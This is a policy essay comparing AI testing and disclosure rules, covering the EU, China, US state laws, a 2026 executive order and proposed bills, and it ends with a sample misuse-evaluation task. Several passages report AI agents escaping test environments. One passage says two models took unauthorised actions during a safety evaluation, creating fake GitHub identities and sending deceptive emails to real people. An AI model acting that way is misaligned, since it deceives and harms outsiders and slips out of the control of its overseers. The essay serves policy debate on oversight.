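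An audit makes it harder for a company to claim that it ran tests it never ran. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework for the coding assistant promises only a multiple-choice test on hacking, the company could pass the audit without anyone finding out whether the assistant can take over a network. The audit is also annual, so a model released in February might be in use for most of a year before an auditor reviews its testing.

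### Testing and disclosure compared

Only the EU and China require testing regardless of what a company has promised, and only the EU's requirement clearly covers dangerous capabilities. The three American laws mainly require disclosure, though Illinois also requires an audit.

| Regime | Testing itself | Published testing policy | Who receives the results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, with state-of-the-art methods | Not required by Article 55 | The AI Office, before release under the code of practice | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
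| China's Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Required for covered public services, mainly for unlawful or harmful content | Not required | The Cyberspace Administration, through the filing | Regulators and outside assessors can use the same methods |
| California, SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Required | The public, in summary | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only what the developer's framework promises | Required, "in detail" | The public, in summary | None required |
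| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Only what the developer's framework promises | Required | The public, in summary | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |

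## Is voluntary testing enough?

Three states have made disclosure a legal duty, but the federal government has relied on voluntary measures that developers can decline without breaking the law. President Trump has asked developers to submit their most capable models for a cybersecurity review. NIST's centre has signed testing agreements with several companies, and six companies have signed a safety accord at the White House.

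### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is largely about defending computer networks. Trump told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He also ordered officials to form a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

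Under Section 3, officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. If the company behind the coding assistant takes part, it can ask the government during development whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the officials choose together. One partner might be a hospital group, which could use the assistant to find security flaws in its own network before criminals get access to the assistant.

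The order does not specify what happens if officials conclude that a model would greatly help criminals. It gives them no power to block the release, and section 3(c) rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmark is also limited to hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks would not be covered. Executive Order 14110 was broader in this respect, since its reporting duty included tests on biological weapons.

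As a commentary in Just Security pointed out, Trump would have needed a statute to make the review compulsory, either an existing one, which he did not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The administration had considered stricter versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a later draft that made it voluntary but allowed up to 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing in May but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight.

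Sacks welcomed the final version. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that companies could complete a 30-day review alongside their other pre-release work without losing time. He expected the review to apply only to models that were a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

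The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the small group of agencies that built it could notice. The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, government contracts and staff with relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

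The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a security firm or a bank, and an organisation that officials turn down currently cannot tell whether it failed to meet a standard or lacked connections in the administration.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret from the public. Developers could train a model on published questions, and a detailed account of which hacking skills worry the NSA would interest attackers. But assessors with security clearances could check the questions without publishing them. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which is awkward in a review that lasts 30 days at most. Checking the benchmark once, before officials apply it to any model, would avoid most of that delay.

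The secrecy also affects planning. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that federal standards usually receive. The firm added that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

### What is public about the framework

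On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the text with a larger group of companies on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same a month later.

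Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meeting, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

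Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the finished product. But if the NSA found in the final month before release that a coding assistant could take over a hospital's network, the company would have little time to retrain it. The company could add filters, restrict access or postpone the launch.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. This exclusion is convenient for American companies that publish weights, and the government has no obvious way to make a foreign laboratory submit a model. But the exclusion also exempts the releases that nobody can reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that some of the models that most worry US officials are open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

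Critics with different politics object to the secrecy of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the most important technology in the world could not be regulated by "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

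### How voluntary is the review?

Events in June 2026 gave Thierer some support. Days after Trump signed the order, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. According to Forlini, the controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen the models' security.

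RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release but did not want it to become the "long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both episodes as proof that the order had in practice created an "involuntary" licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the other side of politics, also concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

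That slightly overstates what the order did, because the government used export controls against Anthropic, which it already had the power to do. A company can still decline the review, but one that has seen a rival's product disappear from the market has a strong reason to accept. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules.

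In 2026, officials could delay a model's release for reasons they had not published, but they could not require testing of a model that a company kept to itself. This system differed from the alternative that opponents of a mandate usually have in mind, in which companies release models when they choose. It already had some of the drawbacks of licensing, especially uncertainty, without the assurance that every dangerous model would be tested.

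### Testing agreements and the government's tester

NIST's centre tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

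The agreements give government scientists access to models before release, which is better than relying on company reports. Their value depends on what the scientists can do with that access and whether anyone learns the results. The centre (now CAISSI) is in a poor state on both counts. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The biology trial with 153 novices, which cost $1.9 million, would have used almost a fifth of that.

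The government appointed a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress results that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

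A customer deciding whether to buy the coding assistant therefore gains very little from the agreements. The centre may have tested the assistant thoroughly, but the customer has no report to read and would not know if the developer had ignored the advice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. The terms became more specific on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

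- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for internal controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls in place;
- also by 31 January, it aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These commitments are specific enough for the public to notice if a company misses them. They also include an external auditor, which California's law does not require and Illinois's will not require until 2028. But the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so they address agents that exceed their instructions. None of the announced commitments is to measure how much a model would help a malicious user.

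According to the Associated Press, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. If an auditor reports that a company's controls are weak, the accord lets the company decide what to do next.

### What developers do without a law

Leading AI companies do a good deal of misuse testing that no federal law requires, and sometimes act on the results to their own disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the version it released more widely refuses requests for them.

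This is roughly what a regulator would want for the coding assistant, and OpenAI had commercial reasons not to do it. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical", ran the tests and chose the restrictions, so the public was relying on its judgement at every step. A company under more financial pressure could rate a similar model one level lower, and no outsider would have the evidence to object.

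A company can also rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a pause by one company may only let a less careful one take the market. But it means that people relying on the pledge can no longer count on it when competition is close, which is when it was most likely to matter.

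AI companies have not consistently published safety reports when they release models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. All three companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they handle severe risks, with exceptions for sensitive information.

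A late report leaves customers and outside researchers with nothing to check during the weeks when people are first using the model, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests. In 2025 such a delay broke only a promise. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary at release, so a similar delay could now violate state law.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic plans to supply desks, badges and laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could see how it ran its tests, which is hard to reconstruct from a report. But they would be there by invitation,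 and the Associated Press points out that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

### The American AI Security Act

The clearest proposal for compulsory review is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced in September 2026 and introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk describes how the bill would work.

The Commerce Department would write rules for covered foundation models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is a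 wider range of harms than Trump's order covers.

The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. After that, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government did not finish on time, the developer could go ahead with deployment.

For the coding assistant, the company would hand over the model and its own test results, and NSA staff might spend a month using the model to attack practice networks. They might recommend that the company let only verified security firms use the model to write exploits. Under Trump's order, the company could ignore the advice, but under the bill it would have to comply.

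The release clause is the bill's most important compromise. It stops officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, and it gives the government a reason to staff the reviews properly. But an overworked reviewer would let dangerous models through by default. Sixty days is enough for repeated attempts at a simulated network attack but not for a laboratory trial like the biology one, because eight weeks of laboratory work would leave almost no time for preparation and analysis. For weapons, the NSA would therefore have to rely on written tests, expert judgement and earlier trials of similar models.

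The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and MeriTalk reported no further action as of mid-November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. At an event on 17 November, Gottheimer argued for mandatory reviews and talked about legislation in the next Congress.

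In June, two other members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill with a different design, the Great American AI Act. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), developers would publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, and independent organisations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them. The draft would also override state laws on AI models for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for NIST's centre, ten times its present budget, but keep the centre's guidelines voluntary.

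Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian-led body. In remarks Nolan quotes, she argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the act in September and add language on containing AI agents.

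### The case for a mandate

Of the arguments for requiring evaluation, competitive pressure has the best recent evidence. Suppose two companies have finished similar coding assistants and a careful evaluation takes a month. If only one company runs it, that company loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers for good. A law requiring both to run it would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic reasons the same way in its revised pledge, and Amodei has made the general point too, saying that Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own but that other parts of his plan to slow the industry down needed coordination among companies and governments.

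Sacks's remark about the 30-day window is more useful as advice about how long a mandatory review should last than as an argument against having one. If companies can run the review alongside other preparations, testing burdens them little and they don't need a law to make them do it, but a compulsory 30-day review would also burden them little.

Ropes & Gray also suggests in reply that voluntary schemes tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" when most of an industry joins, and companies that stay out risk their reputations. This pressure probably works on OpenAI and Google, but less well on a new company with no reputation to lose. It also works badly while the framework is secret, because customers and courts can't compare a company's conduct with a standard they haven't seen.

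Supporters also argue that developers know things about their models that nobody else can find out. A company that discovers in testing that its assistant can take over a network may or may not tell the government. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI, speaking after the 2026 containment failures, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases and see how companies use their models internally.

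The Great American AI Act addresses this through published frameworks and audits, which would reveal a good deal without making companies wait for permission. Whether that is enough depends on what the auditor checks. An audit like the one in Illinois would not reveal that a company's tests were too limited. Arnold's proposal is mainly for learning from incidents after they happen. Neither proposal replaces testing before release, though both would make it easier to catch a company that misreported its results.

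The last argument is that some releases can't be undone. Gottheimer hints at this when he says officials should look at models "before they're deployed". The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly leaves out. Once a company publishes weights, anyone can keep a copy, and defenders can only use later tests to learn what to prepare for. By contrast, the government was able to restrict Fable 5 after its launch because Anthropic ran the model on its own systems. Criminals might have used it in the meantime, but they could not keep it.

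### The case against a mandate

Opponents worry most about delay. Trump said he pulled the May draft because he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China, and RANE's analysts warn that limits on releasing and exporting models could give Chinese companies a victory. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about a third in 60 days, so a model that spent the full 60 days in review would be released with a noticeably smaller lead over its rivals.

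Defenders lose time as well. A hospital that could use the assistant to find holes in its own network has to wait like everyone else. Trump's order partly solves this by letting trusted partners start before the general public, and a mandatory scheme could do the same. Gottheimer replies that reviews would let America "safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way". That is more a slogan than an argument, but the bill's fixed deadline and automatic release do address the fear of indefinite delay. Americans could still download Chinese models, though, while an American competitor was under review.

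Small and open developers have a different complaint. A company with 20 employees can't spare a team to manage a government review. SIIA, the software trade association, was already worried about open developers when NIST drafted its misuse guidelines. A high threshold would exempt most of them, as the August framework reportedly does. But Nolan found that being left out worries them too, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A public threshold would help a little, since an exempt company could show customers that its model was below the level of concern and had not been ignored. An open developer whose model was above the threshold would still bear the full cost of review, and there seems to be no good reason to exempt it, since its release would be permanent.

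Doubts about government capacity are well founded. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber-insurance company Cowbell, is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* as saying that the government "simply isn't equipped to meaningfully oversee frontier AI models on its own". CAISI's troubles support his view. The NSA is far larger and has deep experience of hacking, but it would need other agencies' help with biology and chemistry.

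Even a well-funded tester can fail to contain the models it tests. Nolan reports that in July, during cybersecurity evaluations at Britain's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The Institute had given them internet access and deliberately switched off key safety classifiers. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building new network controls. If this can happen at an institute with eight times CAISSI's budget, a law that required many more such tests without funding containment could do harm.

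Gupta proposed a public-private body that the laboratories would fund and the law would back, and so concedes that somebody should have authority over testing. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using existing research centres, which would also add capacity without a new agency. Both would take time to set up, which is a reason to start with the few most capable models.

Another objection, similar to SIIA's comments to NIST, is that a law could lock in immature testing methods. METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a statute that set a passing score in hours would have been unworkable. This is a good argument against writing a particular test or score into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test, because the EU requires state-of-the-art methods without naming them, and Trump told officials to "maintain" the classified benchmark as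 well as develop it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark as its foundation, although Trump ruled out creating a mandatory system.

Some opponents worry more about government power than about cost. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model is allowed to say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute similarly told The Register that the trusted-partner provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products, and that Anthropic had sued.

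The danger is real, but the June interventions show that officials can exert this kind of pressure without a licensing law. Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the criteria for review, limiting recommendations to the listed harms and letting developers challenge them in court. The American AI Security Act's deadline would prevent officials from punishing a company by delaying its application. The deadline alone would not stop them from issuing unreasonable recommendations on time, and a developer who received them would need a judge who could rule before the model was out of date.

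## Where should a requirement sit, and what should it say?

Congress could create a duty to test through a statute such as the American AI Security Act, but voluntary guidance can also become binding. For example, NIST wrote the SSDF as advice, and from September 2022 to January 2026 federal policy required agencies to make software suppliers promise to follow parts of it.

### How the SSDF became a condition of sale

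President Biden started the process in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. According to OMB (2022), the White House budget office, the order required the government to buy only securely developed software and directed NIST to identify the practices involved. In February 2022, NIST published the SSDF and a companion guide on software supply chains. NIST also advised agency buyers to ask each supplier for a "conformance statement" that its development processes followed the SSDF.

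In September 2022, the budget office turned this advice into an instruction. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) required agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested (formally stated) that it followed secure-development practices. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice had to say so, explain how it was limiting the risk, and draw up a plan. For critical products, agencies could require an outside assessment.

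CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) reduced a deliberately loose framework to a few claims on a standard form. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to state that the company consistently used certain practices, including separating its development environments and checking for vulnerabilities before each release. A signatory who wilfully made a false statement could be committing a crime.

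The form would have done little about misuse, even if NIST had added misuse to the SSDF. According to CISA's mapping, the form's claims draw on 31 of the SSDF's 42 tasks and leave out PW.1.1, the task on threat modelling, where advice on misuse would fit most naturally. Young told agencies to comply with NIST's guidance and "any subsequent updates", but suppliers attested only to what was on the form. A new task would not have reached them until CISA revised the form.

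CISA also exempted software that anyone can obtain free of charge, so an agency that downloaded a free open-weight coding model needed no attestation. The form did not cover other companies' components inside a product either. A company that built its coding assistant on another developer's model attested to its own code and to some steps for limiting the risk from components, but nobody had to attest to how the model was developed.

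The scheme also had a narrow purpose, because the budget office relied on a statute about protecting the government's own information and systems. An agency that buys the coding assistant wants to know that it won't leak the agency's files. Whether the assistant could help another customer attack a hospital makes little difference to the agency's network. The government can set purchasing conditions that protect outsiders, but it would need a different justification from the one behind this form.

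### How the requirement ended

Biden acknowledged a weakness of self-attestation in Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, January 2025), which said that some suppliers committed to security practices but did not fix well-known flaws. He wanted suppliers to send CISA supporting evidence with their attestations. CISA would check a sample, and the national cyber director would publish the results and could refer failures to the attorney general. Biden also told the budget office to add selected practices from the next version of the SSDF to its requirements.

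President Trump removed the evidence programme in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). The order kept the instruction to update the SSDF, but WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors* (2025) notes that it dropped the instruction to build the update into the budget office's requirements.

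The requirement lasted until 23 January 2026, when Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded Young's memo and a companion to it, calling their processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies "may choose" to keep using the form, and each agency head decides what assurance to demand. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the form and related material as discretionary resources.

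Vought had a point about paperwork, and it would apply to misuse evaluations too. A company could truthfully sign a statement that it "conducts misuse evaluations" after giving its assistant a short multiple-choice test. But this route is also fragile. In January 2026, a two-page memo made following the SSDF optional again, although the SSDF itself had not changed.

Buyers can still bind suppliers through individual contracts, using the kind of agreement Booth and colleagues suggest in the AI profile. A government health department could use one to demand misuse test results before buying the coding assistant, but another department could buy the same product without asking for them.

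### Statutes and European standards

A legislature can also write a voluntary standard into law. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from the trade association SIIA, gives Colorado's AI law as an example. As passed in 2024, that law used the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one standard for judging a company's risk management.

A law that refers to the latest version of a NIST document stays up to date without another vote, but it also lets NIST staff change a legal duty by editing the document. SIIA therefore wanted NIST to write each practice as though a regulator might enforce it. SIIA was particularly worried about the advice in AI 800-1 not to widen access to a model until the developer has adequately managed the misuse risk. The draft lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, but SIIA expected people to read the advice as a demand for no risk.

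EU law takes a more orderly approach called "presumption of conformity". The European Commission asks the official standards bodies to write a standard that supports a law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. The standard stays voluntary because those duties come from the law, so a company may use another method, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

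The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on evaluating models with systemic risk. Until one exists, companies can rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the duties the standard covers. ETSI's AI security standard has no test for misuse, so even if the Commission gave it harmonised status, following it would not create a presumption that a company had met the evaluation duty.

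### Four designs

The AI profile is "not a checklist", so adding a misuse task to it would not compel anyone to test. But it would give buyers and lawmakers something to cite, and it might prompt a company that had never thought about misuse to consider it.

NIST or Congress could choose among four designs, or combine them:

| Design | Expertise | Reach | Speed of revision | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
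| Full misuse task in the AI profile | Mainly software security | Companies that use the profile | Slow | None until a buyer or law adopts it |
| Profile task asking for evidence of an evaluation under a separate standard | Misuse specialists write the method | Companies that use the profile | The method can change while the task stays the same | None until a buyer or law adopts it, but the evidence is easy to ask for |
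| Separate standard alone | Misuse specialists | Companies that look for it | Fast when officials want it | None until a buyer or law adopts it |
| Statutory duty | Lawmakers have to borrow it | Every developer the law covers | Slow, unless the law cites a standard | Penalties or orders |

A full task in the profile would bring misuse to the attention of engineers who would never open a document about biological weapons. But the profile covers most tasks in a few sentences, too few to explain how to run an uplift trial. The six people who wrote it all worked in computer security, at NIST, CISA or a consultancy. They would need other specialists' help to write about growing viruses, and would have to keep the advice current.

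NIST has been slow to revise its guidance. Trump's order called for a final update to the SSDF within 120 days of NIST's December 2025 draft, but the update was still in editorial review in November 2026. The AI profile has not changed since July 2024, though models' hacking abilities have improved greatly since then.

The second design avoids most of this by keeping the method out of the profile. A security team that already keeps records of secure development under PO.3 could add a misuse evaluation to them without judging the biology itself. But the team might file a report that nobody reads. This design also depends on a finished standard for misuse evaluation, which NIST doesn't have. For now, a company could work from the draft of AI 800-1 or the EU's code of practice.

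A separate standard would leave the work to people who know the subject, and they can work quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST published its October 2026 incident practices five months after a workshop on the topic, with feedback from a task group of its industry consortium. In July, NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, which could make a standard's tests harder to game. But AI 800-1 went from a first draft to a second in under six months and then stopped, so speed depends on whether an administration wants the document. A separate standard would also not reach a developer who reads only the AI profile.

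Only a statute would bind a company that sells nothing to the government, ignores NIST and gives its weights away. A statute would also stay in force after a change of president unless Congress repealed it. Congress is badly placed to describe a good test, but it can leave the details to a standard, as the EU does. The four designs can therefore support each other, with the duty set in law, the method explained in a separate standard, and a reminder in the profile for engineers to obtain the evidence.

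### A specimen task

The task below illustrates the second design in the format of the AI profile. NIST has not proposed it. Its number follows PW.9, the last practice in the profile's group on producing well-secured software.

| Part of the profile's format | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Practice | **Confirm Misuse Evaluation Before Use and Release (PW.10):** Help ensure that the organization knows how much a model could help a malicious user before people gain access to it. [Not part of SSDF 1.1] |
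| Task | **PW.10.1:** Obtain and keep evidence of a misuse evaluation that follows a recognized external standard, and record how the results affected the decision to use or release the model. [Not part of SSDF 1.1] |
| Priority | High |
| R1 | Apply this task to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any other model that performs about as well as those models on screening tests for the harms in R2. |
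| R2 | Cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks, including attacks that a person directs. |
| R3 | Test the model's capabilities without safeguards. Test the safeguards separately, in the product that users will receive. |
| R4 | Have qualified people who did not develop the model review the evaluation. If the model reaches a capability threshold in the external standard, have outside testers repeat the key tests. |
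| R5 | Repeat the relevant tests after retraining the model, giving it new tools or weakening a safeguard. |
| R6 | Before publishing weights, test versions that skilled staff have modified to increase harmful capabilities. |
| R7 | Complete screening tests before general internal use, and the full evaluation before release. |
| C1 | Consider giving detailed results to the government and publishing a summary. |
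| N1 | AI system producers can use evidence from the AI model producer, but should test any capabilities they add. |
| N2 | A completed evaluation does not by itself show that release is acceptable. |
| Informative References | AI 800-1 (second draft): Objectives 4 and 5 |

A statute would replace "should" with "shall" and name someone to enforce it, but its drafters would face the same choices.

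### Which models and which harms?

Training computation is only a rough indicator of danger, but a company can calculate it before running any tests. R1 therefore covers models above the 10^26 threshold, plus any others that perform as well on inexpensive screening tests. Without that addition, a developer could avoid the requirement by training a smaller model very efficiently.

Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to leave its definition of a covered model partly open, because nobody knows exactly which models are dangerous. That is sensible for guidance, but a company that could be fined needs more certainty about whether its model is covered. A statute should therefore let the company ask the regulator and rely on the reply.

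They also pointed out that biological design tools, specialised models that help scientists design things such as proteins, may be dangerous without being foundation models. R1 could cover these tools, but the external standard would need suitable screening tests, because written questions are no use for testing a tool that produces protein sequences.

The phrase "attacks that a person directs" is meant to cover the attack on the hospital, which California's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out. R2 also sets no minimum number of deaths, because testers can find out whether an assistant can take over a practice network but can't measure how many patients would die if someone used it on a real hospital's network.

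The task leaves out sexual images of children, although AI 800-1 includes them. A developer mainly needs to check that its model won't produce such images, and measuring uplift would add little. The task also leaves out agents that act without instructions, because they need containment more than uplift trials. A legislature might reasonably want duties on both, but a single list of every possible harm would probably lead to many shallow tests.

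### What should count as evidence?

R3 calls for tests with and without safeguards because the two results inform different decisions. The test without safeguards shows what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, which helps the company decide how strong its safeguards need to be. The test of the finished product shows whether those safeguards are strong enough.

The results could form part of a "safety case", which Schuett and colleagues recommend for developers of the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. For the coding assistant, the company might argue that only verified security firms can use the strongest hacking functions, and support this with tests of its identity checks. A reviewer can challenge the steps of such an argument more easily than a single score.

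R4 borrows from PW.2.1 of the SSDF, which already calls for a qualified person who wasn't involved in a design to review it. An internal reviewer is cheap but still works for the company. Outside testers are more independent, but few have the right skills, so R4 limits outside testing to models that reach a threshold.

A company should have to sign the attestation form for misuse even if it attaches an approved outside assessment, because only the company knows whether it gave the testers the right version of the model, enough time and all the tools that users would have. The old attestation scheme did not require a signature in that case, which was a mistake.

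Retesting also needs a different rule from the old form's. Under that form, one attestation covered future versions of a product until the supplier told agencies that its practices had changed. That works for a promise about how a company writes software, but not for a claim about what a model can do, since the next version may be much better at hacking even if the company's practices haven't changed.

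The AI profile's advice to retest after retraining comes closer. But a coding assistant can also become more dangerous when a company lets it run commands or search the web, even if its weights don't change. R5 also calls for retesting after such changes, but only with the relevant tests, so a company that improves the assistant's French would not have to repeat a biology trial.

The company adding those tools may not be the one that trained the model. SIIA argued that managing misuse takes effort from everyone involved, including the original developer and the businesses that build on a model. Under N1, a small firm could rely on the developer's evaluation and test only what it had added, instead of repeating expensive work with less knowledge of the model.

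SIIA also warned that publishing details of misuse risks and safeguards could give attackers a roadmap. This is a fair objection to publishing everything, but it doesn't justify keeping the results from officials. Schuett and colleagues wanted companies to report some information directly to the government. C1 follows that approach and adds a public summary so customers know someone tested the product.

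### Testing before internal use

A model can cause harm before its release. Employees may misuse it, someone may steal it, or it may escape from a test environment, as several models did in 2026. A rule that applies only on release day would not address these risks, and would let a company use a very capable model internally for months without evaluating it.

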